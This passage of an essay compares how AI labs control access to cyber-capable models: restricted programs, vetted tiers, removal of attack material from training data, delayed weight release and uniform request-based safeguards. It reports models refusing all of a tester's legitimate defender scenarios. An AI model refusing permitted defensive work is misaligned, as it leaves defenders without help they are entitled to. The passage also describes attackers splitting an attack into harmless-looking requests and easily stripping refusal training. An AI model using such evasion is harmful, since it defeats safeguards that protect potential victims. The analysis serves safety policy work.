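In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations under Project Glasswing. A short list of users makes each one easier to vet and supervise, which matters most when a single bad account could do great damage. Firefox's results show how much a well-chosen participant can do. Most defenders, however, get no direct access. In its April plan, OpenAI rejected limiting access to "a very small number of approved partners", without naming Anthropic.

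Glasswing also does little for defenders who use Anthropic's ordinary models. In raesene's tests, Claude Fable 5 refused all six scenarios, just as OpenAI's filter blocked GPT-5.5. Glasswing suits the most dangerous models and Blue suits those one level down, so a developer could reasonably use both. OpenAI has moved toward this by requiring further approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

The Chinese lab Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October, instead of restricting who could use the model. This requires no vetting and can still have an effect after people download the model, while they can easily remove refusal training. But it also withholds useful knowledge from defenders. Its effect may be limited, because finding flaws draws on general programming skill, and *Asymmetry by Design* notes that others can cheaply improve a model's cyber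 abilities with further training.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That is a very short head start for defenders, because fixes can take months to reach users.

**Uniform safeguards** would treat every user alike, with no identity checks and no approved accounts to steal. Linder and colleagues suggest a promising approach, which is to judge each request by its technical content, including how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm could follow and how often legitimate users need such help. Scanning a private codebase for common flaws completes little of an attack. Writing an exploit for each flaw completes more, and finding vulnerable targets online and attacking them completes nearly all of it.

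Attackers can get around such a rule by splitting an attack into small, harmless-looking requests. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an attack Anthropic documented in 2025, as an example, and recommend additional controls that analyze requests together. Those controls work better if the provider knows which requests come from the same person, so verified identities are of some use even in a uniform system.

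Better uniform rules could still reduce the number of people who need Blue by allowing everyone more code review and malware analysis. They can't help the analyst who needs a React exploit to test a patch, because any uniform rule that gives the analyst the code also gives it to an intruder.
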